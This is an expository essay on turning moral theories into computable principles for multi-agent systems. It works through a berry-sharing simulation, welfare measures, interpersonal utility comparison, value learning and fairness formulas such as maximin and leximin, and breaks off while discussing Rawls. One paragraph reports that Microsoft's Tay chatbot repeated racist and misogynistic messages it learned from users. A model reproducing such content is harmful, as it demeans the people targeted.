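# Operationalising normative ethics in multi-agent systems

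## From a moral theory to a judgement someone can act on

Normative ethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what makes actions right or wrong. Its answers tend to be too general for a program to act on. A utilitarian, for example, holds that we should bring about as much well-being as we can, and a Kantian holds that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. Operationalising such a principle means stating it precisely enough for a machine to compute or a person to check. Computer scientists have been attempting this for roughly two decades, at first mostly with single machines and more recently with multi-agent systems. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. In a multi-agent system, several agents share an environment and each one's actions affect the others.

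Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, calls ethics inherently multi-agent because it involves one party's concern for another. An agent with no others around it cannot be unfair, though it can still be wasteful or clumsy.

### Four agents and twelve berries

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simulation of four agents and twelve berries on a grid. An agent can walk, eat a berry, or throw one to another agent. Each step reduces its health by 0.01 and each berry it eats restores 0.1, so one berry offsets ten steps. An agent dies when its health reaches zero. Whenever an agent eats a berry, a new one grows at a random spot. All the agents can see how well off the others are.

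In one version, the grid is a community garden where each agent may harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. In another, short agents see only the berries on the ground and tall agents see only those in the trees. In both versions, one agent can have a full bag while its neighbour goes hungry, though neither has done anything to deserve it. The agents can remedy this by throwing berries to each other, if they learn to do so.

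Agents on the rich plots may instead learn to eat or hoard all the berries they pick, and the others may do the same when they can. If so, keeping berries becomes a norm, a standard of behaviour that holds in the group. Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it, which among four agents means all of them. A newcomer that learns by copying the society around it will copy this norm as readily as a kinder one. But the fact that everyone keeps their berries doesn't show whether they ought to, a problem philosophers call the is-ought gap. Woodgate and colleagues turn to normative ethics for this reason, since a principle with its own justification gives the designer a basis for criticising what the group does. Somebody still has to choose the principle, and people disagree about which to choose.

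### What the main theories ask

The main families of moral theory emphasise different parts of a situation in which an agent has a spare berry and a neighbour is close to starving.

Consequentialists judge an action only by its consequences. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, add up the well-being of everyone the action affects and look for the largest total. In the berry world, a berry restores 0.1 health to whoever eats it, so total health is the same whoever gets the berry, until an agent is about to die. A consequentialist who cares most about the worst-off agent will favour throwing the berry to that agent much earlier.

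Deontologists judge an action by whether it conforms to duties, rules and rights, whatever its results. They would ask whether the agent had promised the berry to someone, or whether the berry was the agent's to give. In Immanuel Kant's version, the most famous, an agent should act only on a rule that it could will everyone to follow.

Virtue ethics starts from character, so judging an act means working out what a generous or just agent would do in the same position. Throwing a berry once is little evidence of an agent's character, because a stingy agent might also throw one now and then for reasons of its own.

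Contractualists look for principles that people could agree to live under. John Rawls defines these as the principles people would accept under a suitably described social contract, and T. M. Scanlon as those nobody could reasonably reject. The agent on the barren allotment seems to have decent grounds for rejecting the principle "each keeps what its own plot grows". Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, treats both ideas as ways of generating rules and so places them under deontology. Many surveys of machine ethics don't give contractualism its own heading.

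Bench-Capon's own food-sharing example shows that a theory's judgement depends heavily on which facts it treats as relevant. His agents either work or play through the summer. In winter the workers have a surplus, and those who played must ask for food or die. In Aesop's fable the ant refuses the grasshopper, who chose to be idle, but in the parable of the Prodigal Son the father forgives and gives. The grasshopper and the agent with the barren allotment are equally hungry, so a principle that considers only hunger will treat them alike. Whether it should is a moral question, and the two stories differ on what the idle are owed.

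These theories differ in kind from the lists of values in most AI guidelines. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2024) defines an ethical principle as a rule, inferred from philosophical theory, that implies which actions are morally acceptable. It treats transparency and accountability separately, as ends that a well-made system should promote. An earlier draft of the survey, *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), also listed privacy among these ends, which it called "AI keystones". Naming a value does not specify how to act on it. Everyone in the garden can favour fairness while one wants equal shares, another wants shares in proportion to work, and a third wants the hungriest fed first. Woodgate and Ajmeri give the example of hiring, where egalitarianism, the view that human beings are in some fundamental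 sense equal, can turn "fairness" into the rule that opportunities must be equally open to all applicants. An auditor can check whether an employer has broken that rule.

### Better, permitted, required

A principle can yield two kinds of judgement, and a good deal of confusion in system design comes from conflating them. An evaluative judgement rates something, such as an outcome, as good or bad, or ranks it as better or worse than another. A deontic judgement classifies an action as required, permitted or forbidden.

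Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, lists five differences between evaluative categories, such as good and bad, and deontic ones, such as required and forbidden. The most obvious is that goodness comes in degrees and requirement does not; no action is "somewhat forbidden" or "more required" than another. There is also a neutral zone between good and bad, but no such midpoint between required and forbidden. Bad is the reverse of good and not just its absence, whereas forbidden means not permitted. The deontic terms can be defined through one another (an action is required when not doing it is not permitted), but nothing similar holds for good, since it can be good to do a thing and also good not to do it. Last, whether an action is required depends on what else the agent could have done, in a way that its goodness does not. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) present Berker's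 list to an AI audience in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, but they reverse this last contrast, apparently by mistake.

Even careful researchers sometimes treat moral categories as points on a scale. Berker cites a much-quoted psychology study by Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser, who asked people to rate actions from 1 to 7, with 1 for forbidden, 4 for permissible and 7 for obligatory. It is unclear what a 3 would mean, since an action can't be slightly forbidden.

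A learning agent computes scores for actions, but its designer often wants a verdict. Suppose throwing a berry scores 0.8 and eating it scores 0.7. Throwing is then better, but this makes eating forbidden only if the designer adds the claim that agents must always do what is best. Some consequentialists accept that claim, which leaves an agent no choice except between actions tied for best. The designer should state the claim explicitly because it is part of a moral theory.

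Knoks and Slavkovik add two further classes of judgement. One concerns whether a response is fitting. Donating to Doctors Without Borders is a fitting response to the fact that people are dying, but not to the fact that most doctors have brown eyes. The other concerns reasons, the facts that count for or against an action. This class matters most for design.

### The promise and the drowning child

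Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but you can save a drowning child only by breaking the promise. You are required to save the child, but the promise still counts in favour of going to dinner. This explains why you owe your friend an apology afterwards, even though you did the right thing. Knoks and Slavkovik use this case to separate contributory judgements, which feed into an assessment, from overall judgements, which state its result. Philosophers usually call a reason like the promise a *pro tanto* reason, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, meaning that it favours the action as far as it goes.

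*Weighing Reasons*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives one standard rule for getting from reasons to a verdict. An option is permissible just when no alternative has weightier reasons behind it, and required when it is the only permissible option. Suppose the child's life has an illustrative weight of 100 and the promise 25. If saving the child and keeping the promise are the only two options, saving the child is required.

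Judging whether an action is permissible gets harder with a third option. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a child is in a burning building and you can save it only by suffering severe burns. If your only alternative is to stand by, doing so seems permissible, since most people think morality does not demand that much. But if you could also go to a café where you have promised to meet a friend, standing by becomes wrong, because you could avoid the burns and keep your promise. One explanation is that the weight of a reason can vary with the option it competes against. Avoiding burns is a powerful reason to stand by rather than attempt the rescue, but no reason to stand by rather than go to the café. An engineer who gives an agent a new action can therefore make an existing action impermissible without changing it.

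Some facts matter without being reasons themselves. If someone threatened you into making a promise, the threat may cancel the promise's force. A program that stored each consideration as a fixed number would not capture this.

The distinction between considerations and verdicts also helps when people disagree about moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that it is right to donate to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying. They disagree about why those deaths are a reason to donate, with the utilitarian pointing to bad consequences and the Kantian to human dignity. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that the shared reason is compatible with either explanation. Two designers can thus agree on what an agent should take into account, and often on what it should do, without agreeing on the underlying theory. The distinction also sets a modest standard for explanation, which is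 that an agent should name a consideration behind its action. "It maximised the reward" does not meet that standard.

### From Rawls to a thrown berry

Several steps separate a theory from an assessment of how a group of agents behaves. The berry world has all of them.

1. The theory is Rawls's account of justice.
2. From it comes a principle, maximin: make the position of the worst-off member as good as possible.
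3. The principle needs information. Someone must decide who the stakeholders are, meaning everyone whose interests the decision affects, and how to measure their well-being. Woodgate and colleagues calculate a number from an agent's health and the berries in its bag.
4. A formula or test applies the principle to that information. Here it takes the lowest of the four numbers before and after an action and checks whether it has risen.
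5. A decision procedure turns the result into a choice. These agents receive a bonus for raising the lowest number and a penalty for passing up the chance, and they learn from both.
6. The choices of all the agents together produce the behaviour of the group, which nobody chose as such. Two well-meaning agents can throw their berries to the same neighbour while the fourth starves.
7. Finally someone assesses the result, for instance by comparing this society with one whose agents lack the principle.

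A failure at any step can spoil sound work at the others. A correct formula for maximin is no help if the well-being measure leaves out what the stakeholders care about. Steps four and five are easy to conflate, and Bench-Capon warns against doing so. Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism, offered it as a criterion for judging actions and never expected people to calculate every consequence before each decision. An agent can meet that criterion by following a rule of thumb that takes much less calculation. This answers critics who object that nobody could calculate all the consequences of every act for every person.

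Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, instead divide the field into three stages: the source of moral guidance, the decision, and the evaluation. Their survey mainly covers methods for a single agent, which may be why it has no separate stage for what the group does.

The decision-maker may be the agent or the person who designs, approves or oversees the system. Bench-Capon assigns the moral theory entirely to the designers. On this view, a "deontological" agent merely follows rules that a human chose, and only the human follows them for the sake of the moral law. Other researchers want more from the machine. James Moor's 2006 classification, which Zhong and colleagues adopt, has four levels. The first is devices that merely have moral effects, such as the robot camel jockeys that replaced enslaved children in Qatar. The second is machines programmed to avoid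 wrongdoing, such as a cash dispenser that dispenses the correct amount. The third is "explicit" ethical agents, which represent moral principles and reason with them. The fourth is full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will, as humans do. Most current research aims at the third level, and the berry agents, which have a maximin test built in, roughly belong there.

### Writing the principle in, or letting the agent learn it

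Designers have three broad ways to get a principle into an agent. In top-down design, they write it in directly. Felix Lindner and colleagues, for example, gave an agent the rule that it may not perform any action that causes harm. A reader can inspect and dispute such a rule. But Woodgate and Ajmeri point out that designers have to translate a philosophical idea into something a machine can process, which can lose some of its meaning, and each exception makes the rule longer.

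In bottom-up design, the agent learns from examples of human behaviour or judgement, with no theory supplied. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues had a program infer from demonstrations that Pac-Man should leave the ghosts uneaten. The designer doesn't have to formalise a moral theory, but the agent may learn the wrong lesson or fail in situations unlike its examples. The is-ought gap also remains, because data on how people behave or judge don't establish how they should. Hybrid design combines top-down and bottom-up methods, usually by fixing the principle in advance and letting the agent learn how to follow it in practice. The berry agents are hybrids because the designers specified maximin and the agents learned when to throw. The boundaries between these categories aren't sharp, and Zhong and colleagues concede that readers may disagree about whether a design is hybrid or bottom-up.

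Much of the learning in this field is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each moment the environment is in some *state*, which includes where the berries are and how healthy each agent is. The agent picks an *action*, such as a step north or a throw. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that is positive for, say, eating a berry and negative for dying. Over many rounds the agent adjusts its *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to each state, to maximise its expected total reward. An action with a poor immediate reward can still belong to the best policy, as when an agent walks a long way across empty ground to reach a full bush. Designers shape what the agent learns mainly by choosing the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that a high reward amounts to a moral judgement of any kind in several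 well-known designs.

### Where the research came from

Machine ethics emerged as a field in the mid-2000s, around Moor's classification, a symposium that Michael and Susan Anderson reported on in 2007, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines*. Its researchers wanted to build artificial moral agents, usually one at a time, and took their material from moral philosophy and their tools mainly from logic. In the neighbouring field of value alignment, researchers try to make machines act in line with human values and are less attached to particular moral theories. Researchers in another neighbouring field, normative multi-agent systems, study how programs represent norms, reason with them and deal with violations, but these norms need not be moral and can include rules about which side of a corridor to use.

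Reinforcement learning has since become a popular way of building moral agents. Knoks and Slavkovik think philosophy now has less influence as a result, with designers treating moral good as one more goal to put into a reward.

The unit of study also shifted. In *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) studied whole systems in which people and technical agents work together, an outlook they call macro ethics. Their 2024 survey grew out of the same programme. They collected 81 papers in three rounds of searching between May 2022 and February 2024, and used them to build a taxonomy of 21 ethical principles that computer scientists had discussed or used.

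The figure of 21 includes the three parent theories, deontology, virtue ethics and consequentialism, as well as their branches and sub-branches, so utilitarianism, act utilitarianism and hedonic act utilitarianism count as three entries. Contractualism has no branch. Maximin is placed under consequentialism, next to utilitarianism, although Rawls argued for it from a social contract. That placement is sensible for an engineer who needs to know what to compute, but it leaves out the philosophical argument for maximin. Woodgate and Ajmeri left out the ethics of care because philosophers dispute whether it is a separate theory, and non-Western traditions because they would need their own taxonomies.

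The survey also shows what research had not yet covered. Most of the papers discuss either ethics in general terms or how a system might represent it. Many name "deontology" or "consequentialism" without specifying a version, which makes them hard to implement and harder to compare. Most of the papers whose agents do make decisions concern a single agent or a central mechanism that decides for everybody. Woodgate and Ajmeri's tables list only five works on decentralised groups, in which each agent must decide for itself, as in the berry garden.

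## What must be known before a principle can be applied

Before an agent can help its worst-off neighbour, somebody must decide who counts as a neighbour, what makes a neighbour badly off, and which other facts about the neighbours matter. The agent's formula can't run without these inputs, so designers answer these questions whether or not they notice.

In the berry simulation, the stakeholders are the four agents. Outside a simulation, an agent usually acts for a person, so its "health" matters only because it represents that person's interests. Its actions can also affect people who have no agent. Suppose a fifth person lives next to the garden, has no agent, and is hungrier than any of the four. If the designer counts her, maximin puts her first until someone feeds her. Counting her changes a utilitarian sum less, because she affects only the decisions in which she would gain or lose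 something. Woodgate and Ajmeri list the question of whose consequences count as an ongoing difficulty for consequentialism.

### Four ways to be worst off

Any principle about distributing things needs a definition of welfare before anyone can implement it. Woodgate and Ajmeri found that this was true of every principle in their taxonomy, which is a little too strong, since one can check a rule against lying without measuring anybody's well-being. The candidate definitions they list are pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, resources such as income and assets, and what the economist Amartya Sen calls capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do.

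Imagine that the four garden agents act for four people, with these invented figures:

| Person | Enjoyment of life (out of 10) | Share of wants satisfied | Berries held | Bushes within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 70% | 6 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 40% | 9 | 7 |
| Cho | 7 | 80% | 1 | 6 |
| Dev | 8 | 90% | 5 | 2 |

Each of the four agents is worst off by a different measure. Ana is gloomy, Ben wants far more than he has, and Cho owns almost nothing. Dev is short, can reach very few bushes, and lives largely on gifts. Applying maximin therefore means helping a different person under each measure, and the kind of help differs too. A berry is what Cho lacks, but it may do little for Ana's gloom, and a ladder would help Dev more.

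Each measure has a familiar weakness. Pleasure is hard to measure, and philosophers still argue over whether some pleasures are "higher" than others. Preference satisfaction lets people define their own good, but it gives Ben a stronger claim than Cho merely because his tastes are expensive, and Cho may be content only because she has stopped expecting more. Resources are easy to count, but people differ in what they can do with the same bag of berries. Capabilities take account of that difference, but someone has to draw up a list of abilities and weight them.

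The measure in the berry simulation combines an agent's health with the berries in its bag, so it mostly measures resources. In the version with tall and short agents, a short agent that has just received a full bag scores well, even though it still can't see the berries in the trees and will be hungry again once the bag is empty.

An egalitarian also needs to know what to equalise. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe one proposal that equalises the satisfaction of preferences. They write that the principle *maximises* disparity between stakeholders, but they must mean "minimises", and an engineer who implemented it as written would increase inequality.

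### Facts that only some principles need

Knowing people's well-being is not enough to apply every principle. Some depend on how people came to be well or badly off, and others on what the agent was trying to do.

| Principle | What someone must find out | Where the answer can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, maximin | How well off each person is | Welfare economics, psychology |
| Proportionalism: shares should match contributions | What each person put in, and on what terms | Law, economics |
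| Luck egalitarianism: nobody should be worse off through bad luck | Which disadvantages people chose | Sociology, the people affected |
| Equal autonomy: everyone should have enough freedom | What options people have, and whether they are competent to choose | Law, psychology, the people affected |
| Envy-freeness: nobody should prefer another's share | How each person values every share | The people affected, by methods from welfare economics |
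| Principles about intention | What the agent was aiming at | Law and psychology for humans, the design for machines |

To divide goods in proportion to *contribution*, a designer must first decide what counts as contribution. Suppose one gardener picks 15 berries from a rich plot in 100 steps, while another takes 300 steps to find 5 on a barren one. If they divide the 20 berries in proportion to output, the first gets 15 and the second 5. If they divide them in proportion to effort, measured in steps, the first gets 5 and the second 15. Under the libertarian version of proportionalism, shares depend on what people brought to the arrangement when they consented to it. Under the desert-based version, they depend on effort. Either version would give little to someone whose disability keeps them from contributing, unless the designer also corrects for luck.

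The *luck* principle is no easier to apply. Sociologists can estimate how strongly birth predicts income across a population, but an agent deciding about one hungry neighbour needs to know how much of that hunger resulted from the neighbour's own choices. Woodgate and Ajmeri found no system that had implemented it. They also report the computer scientist Reuben Binns's objection that some chosen disadvantages deserve compensation anyway, such as those of people who look after dependants.

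Researchers use *autonomy* in two senses. In Woodgate and Ajmeri's taxonomy, it is an amount of freedom, which requires a decent range of options and the competence to choose among them. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), respecting autonomy means not interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent. In one example, a pedestrian steps into the road without noticing a car, and a passer-by drags her back. Her plan was to cross if no car was coming, so the passer-by has used force without violating her autonomy. To judge the case correctly, an agent needs to know her plan and the conditions attached to it, which a camera would not record.

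In economics, a person *envies* another if they would rather have the other's share than their own. Checking for envy among four people requires each person's valuation of all four shares, 16 in total. But it doesn't require comparing one person's well-being with another's, because each person compares the shares using only their own valuations.

Some principles treat harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect, so applying them requires knowing the agent's *intention*. Courts infer a person's intention from conduct and circumstances. For a machine, the designer has to specify which internal states count as aims, and a learning agent may have no state that clearly qualifies.

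The people affected are the best source for several of these inputs. Organised ways of consulting them include the SLEEC process, which gathers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements.

### Comparing one person's well-being with another's

The table gave Ana 3 points for enjoyment and Ben 6, as though a point meant the same for both. Economists have long doubted that anything could justify this assumption. A utility function gives higher numbers to the options a person prefers, and many different sets of numbers do that equally well.

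Suppose a berry would raise Ana's utility from 2 to 5 and Ben's from 4 to 5. Ana gains 3 and Ben gains 1, so a utilitarian gives the berry to Ana. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, they still describe the same preferences, but his gain becomes 10 and the utilitarian gives the berry to him. Maximin compares levels instead of gains, so it is sensitive to a different change. If we subtract 3 from each of Ben's original numbers, the gains stay the same, but Ben now starts at 1 and replaces Ana as the worst-off.

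The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). He also proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can satisfy five plausible-looking conditions at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen concluded from this theorem that rankings alone carry too little information for good social choices. The garden example supports his conclusion, since two agents can both rank "I get the berry" first when one is starving and the other merely likes berries. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, likewise argue that the most promising way around Arrow's result is to allow comparisons of well-being.

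The comparisons still need a source. In a simulation, the designer can stipulate them, as Woodgate and colleagues did by giving every agent the same health scale. For people, the designer can count something public, such as berries or reachable bushes, though the count may miss how life goes for them. Another option is to rescale everybody's utility to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. This treats people alike in one sense, but a person choosing between two flavours of jam is then treated as having as much at stake as a person choosing between life and death.

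The most developed recent reply comes from Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. On their definition, people's utilities are comparable when they share a unit of measurement. Let φₜ(x) be the situation x with t units of some common good added. The good is a shared unit if, for every person,

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t.

Any consistent way of changing the situation step by step can serve as the good, even if it isn't a physical commodity, provided that people prefer more of it and that adding the same amount to two situations never reverses anyone's preference between them. Some groups of utility functions have no such unit, so the definition rules out some comparisons. Where a unit exists, a planner who uses the comparisons it supports and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions must be a utilitarian.

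But more than one unit may fit the same preferences. Suppose each person in the garden cares only about how many berries they have. At least two units fit that preference. If the unit is one more berry for everyone, each person's utility is their number of berries, and a utilitarian will be indifferent about who gets the next one. If the unit is a doubling of everyone's berries, utility is the base-two logarithm of the number. Someone who goes from one berry to two then gains 1, while someone who goes from ten to eleven gains about 0.14, so a utilitarian should give the berry to the person who has fewer.

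Caradonna and Raines accept that different units will generally produce different utilitarian rankings, and that choosing between them takes further economic or normative considerations. They also don't claim that their numbers measure what people feel. Their comparison is therefore precise but not morally neutral. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when we can compare both gains and levels, the feasible rules remain insensitive to a range of distributional issues.

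### Learning what people value

If designers can't work out what matters to people by reasoning alone, they might find out by observing or asking them. They can start from lists that psychologists have compiled. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which he tested in 20 countries, includes benevolence and achievement. But a list of values doesn't specify what benevolence means in a burning building, and practitioners of value sensitive design, a method for building values into technology, prefer to ask the stakeholders in each domain.

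Two papers from February 2026 describe attempts to learn both the meaning of each value and the importance people attach to it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the motorway, although it is worse on the value she weights more heavily. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the weights mean nothing apart from the units. If efficiency were measured in units a tenth the size, its scores would be −18 and −21, and the same driver would take the city route.

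The method has two stages. In the first, experts compare pairs of action sequences on a single value and report how much better one is than the other. The researchers turn this into a number between 0 and 1:

y = exp(A(τ)) / [exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′))],

where A(τ) is how well the sequence τ serves the value. Equal sequences give 0.5, and a one-point advantage gives about 0.73. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce the comparisons. The second stage is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. The program guesses an agent's weights, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, checks how often that behaviour takes each action in each state, and adjusts the weights until the frequencies match.

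In a simulated high-rise fire, the two values were professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives above all else. The program recovered the agents' weights to within 0.002. It did worse on a simulated road network based on part of Shanghai. For a traveller who gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, it learned weights of roughly 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These still agreed with the traveller's preferences on 95% of test pairs, because roads that save fuel there also tend to save time. The learned weights could therefore predict the traveller's preferences well while including a concern for the environment that the traveller didn't have. That error would start to matter where faster roads used more fuel.

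These conditions were favourable because all the agents were simulated and chose according to their values, and in the second stage the program had access to their full policies. A real observer would have only a sample of trips.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from individuals to a population. The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means but differ in how much they care about it. Each agent says which of two action sequences it prefers overall and which better serves each value. The program assigns each agent to the cluster that best predicts its answers, re-estimates the shared meanings and the weight each cluster gives to each value, and repeats. It also learns a policy for each cluster and asks the agents about the resulting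 behaviour, because scores fitted to old comparisons can fail on new behaviour.

With 15 simulated firefighters, the clusters matched their members' preferences on 96.8% of test comparisons, compared with 92.2% for an existing method and 91.5% for an earlier version of the same program without the follow-up questions. In a harder driving simulation with 28 agents, the figures were 90.8%, 89.0% and 77.1% respectively. The program summarised the 14 different value systems in the driving simulation in four to six clusters, and its learned meaning of comfort matched the agents' judgements on only about 75% of comparisons.

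The researchers built these societies with a single shared meaning for each value, so the tests couldn't show what happens when the assumption of near-agreement fails. That assumption could easily fail. One gardener may use "fairness" to mean balanced give and take and another to mean an equal division of the work, and changing the weights won't reconcile the two meanings.

The answers people are allowed to give also limit what a program can learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual practice of making people choose between two options when they might consider them incomparable. Vamplew's group let agents declare indifference, which is different from incomparability. If you are indifferent between two jobs, a small pay rise in one should make you prefer it, but if you can't compare them, it may not. Pooling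 people's answers brings further problems, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) discusses cases where the learned reward ranks two options against a unanimous preference.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

Learning weights from agents' behaviour doesn't close the is-ought gap. If hoarding had become the norm in the berry garden, a program that learned from the behaviour there would correctly infer that the agents give sharing almost no weight, but that wouldn't show how much weight they should give it.

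In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kim and colleagues base their case against learning ethics purely from data mainly on the is-ought gap. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's formulation that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. One of their example premises, that few people tell the truth, doesn't settle whether a machine may lie. Their practical example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from the public. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down.

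Training only on good behaviour requires someone to decide which behaviour is good, and the learned system can't supply that standard without circularity. Designers can't simply leave this decision to moral philosophers either, since Kim and colleagues cite studies in which professional ethicists' judgements about cases were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's.

A defender of learning can close the logical gap by adding a premise, such as "machines ought to have our values no matter what". Kim and colleagues concede that this makes the argument valid, but reply that the premise needs a justification, which facts about our behaviour can't provide.

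Their alternative is to start from independently justified principles and use observation only to establish the facts. For example, a driver may want to join a busy road without waiting for a gap. The utilitarian principle permits this only if no other ethical option would produce more utility. In some parts of the world, other drivers expect the manoeuvre and make room. Where they don't, it causes accidents, so waiting is better. A survey of drivers' attitudes is therefore relevant because it helps predict what will happen, not because people's approval makes pulling out right.

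This improves on imitation because prejudice in the data can still mislead the system about the facts, but it no longer becomes the standard of conduct. That standard now depends entirely on the principles, and Kim and colleagues say they don't try to defend the ones they have chosen. They present them as grounded in the logic of action, where an agent who takes some reasons to justify an act must accept the same reasons from anyone else, but they give no argument for this starting point to someone who rejects it.

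Someone who accepts the principle still needs to know more before applying it. In a footnote, Kim and colleagues allow that maximising the minimum utility (maximin) might be the rational way to take everyone into account, but they adopt the simple sum because it seems close enough for many practical purposes. It isn't close in the berry garden, where who eats a berry usually doesn't affect the sum but does matter under maximin. The principle also leaves open whether to measure Ana's enjoyment or Cho's empty bag.

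Moral judgements about cases are also needed to test principles. Woodgate and Ajmeri, who favour starting from principles too, found difficulties with every principle in their taxonomy and infer that each will sometimes lead to an unfair outcome. To recognise such an outcome as unfair, we need a judgement that doesn't come from the principle being tested. Philosophers routinely revise principles in light of such judgements, so it would be odd to forbid designers from doing the same. The is-ought argument shows that a record of what people think can't justify a principle by itself. Their considered judgements may still be evidence about which principles are sound, though this evidence is biased and needs checking.

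Experiments alone don't settle which principle to use. In *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences*, Woodgate (2023) simulated a household whose members disagree about the heating, and compared the principles by their effects on health, wealth and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In her preliminary results, maximin was best for raising payoffs and egalitarianism was best for distributing resources fairly. A designer choosing between them must therefore first decide whether payoffs or their distribution matter more, which is much of what the two principles disagree about.

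## Principles about outcomes as formulas

Suppose someone has settled how to measure well-being, so that each person in the garden has a score on one shared scale. Suppose too that only three allocations are possible. Allocation A gives Ana, Ben and Cho 10 points each and Dev 2, or (10, 10, 10, 2) for short. Allocation B is (7, 7, 7, 5) and allocation C is (4, 4, 4, 4). The best-known formulas disagree about which to choose:

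| Principle | What it computes | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | All the scores added together | 32 | 26 | 16 | A |
| Maximin | The lowest score | 2 | 5 | 4 | B |
| Equality | Total distance from the average (less is better) | 12 | 3 | 0 | C |
| Gini index | Half the average gap between two people, divided by the average score (less is better) | 0.188 | 0.058 | 0 | C |
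| Nash product | All the scores multiplied together | 2,000 | 1,715 | 256 | A |
| α-fairness with α = 2 | Minus the sum of 1/score | −0.80 | −0.63 | −1.00 | B |
| Generalised Gini function | A weighted average that favours the lowest scores | 5.73 | 5.93 | 4.00 | B |

In the formulas below, uᵢ is the score of person i, n is the number of people, m is their average score, and W is how good the allocation is.

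### Adding up the scores

The utilitarian formula, W = Σuᵢ, gives A the highest score because a point of well-being counts the same whoever has it. Dev has 2 points in A and could have had 5, and the standard complaint is that maximising the sum sacrifices him for the others' benefit. Woodgate and Ajmeri list this among the difficulties with utilitarianism.

A utilitarian can answer that B has losers too, since moving from A to B takes 9 points in total from Ana, Ben and Cho and gives Dev only 3. The critic has to explain why Dev's gain outweighs their loss, and the natural answer is that he has much less than they do. The sum doesn't reflect that difference, so (10, 10, 10, 2) and (8, 8, 8, 8) count as equally good.

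Utilitarians also point out that their theory tends to favour the poor, because a berry does more good to a hungry person than to a full one. The scores here measure well-being rather than berries, so they already include this effect, and it can't be counted again in Dev's favour.

The conflict also depends on having only three options. If the others could transfer well-being to Dev without loss, they could turn A into (8, 8, 8, 8), which all four would prefer to B. A designer whose formulas disagree should therefore look for missing options before choosing between them. Kim and colleagues limit the harm in another way, by using the sum to choose only among actions that their other principles allow.

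### Starting from the bottom

Maximin uses W = min uᵢ and picks B, on the view that the person with least has the first claim. W depends only on the lowest score, so (5, 5, 5, 5) rates as highly as B even though it leaves three people worse off. Leximin (lexicographic maximin) fixes this by sorting each allocation from the lowest score to the highest, comparing the lowest scores, and moving to the next-lowest scores whenever there is a tie. B then wins at the second step, with 7 against 5. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) applies leximin to schemes in which patients swap incompatible donors. Each patient-donor pair's score is its probability of getting a match, and leximin first maximises the lowest of these probabilities.

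Both rules impose large losses on some people for a tiny gain to the worst-off person. They rank (5.1, 5.1, 5.1, 5.1) above B, even though moving from B to that outcome takes 1.9 points from each of three people to give Dev a tenth of a point.

The result also depends on whether the formula is applied to individuals or groups. Suppose a designer treats Ana and Ben as one class and Cho and Dev as another, and gives each class its average score. The worse-off class then scores 6 in both A and B, so maximin no longer ranks B above A.

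Designers usually credit maximin to John Rawls. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, traces it to his difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. But Rawls's theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) differs from the formula in several ways.

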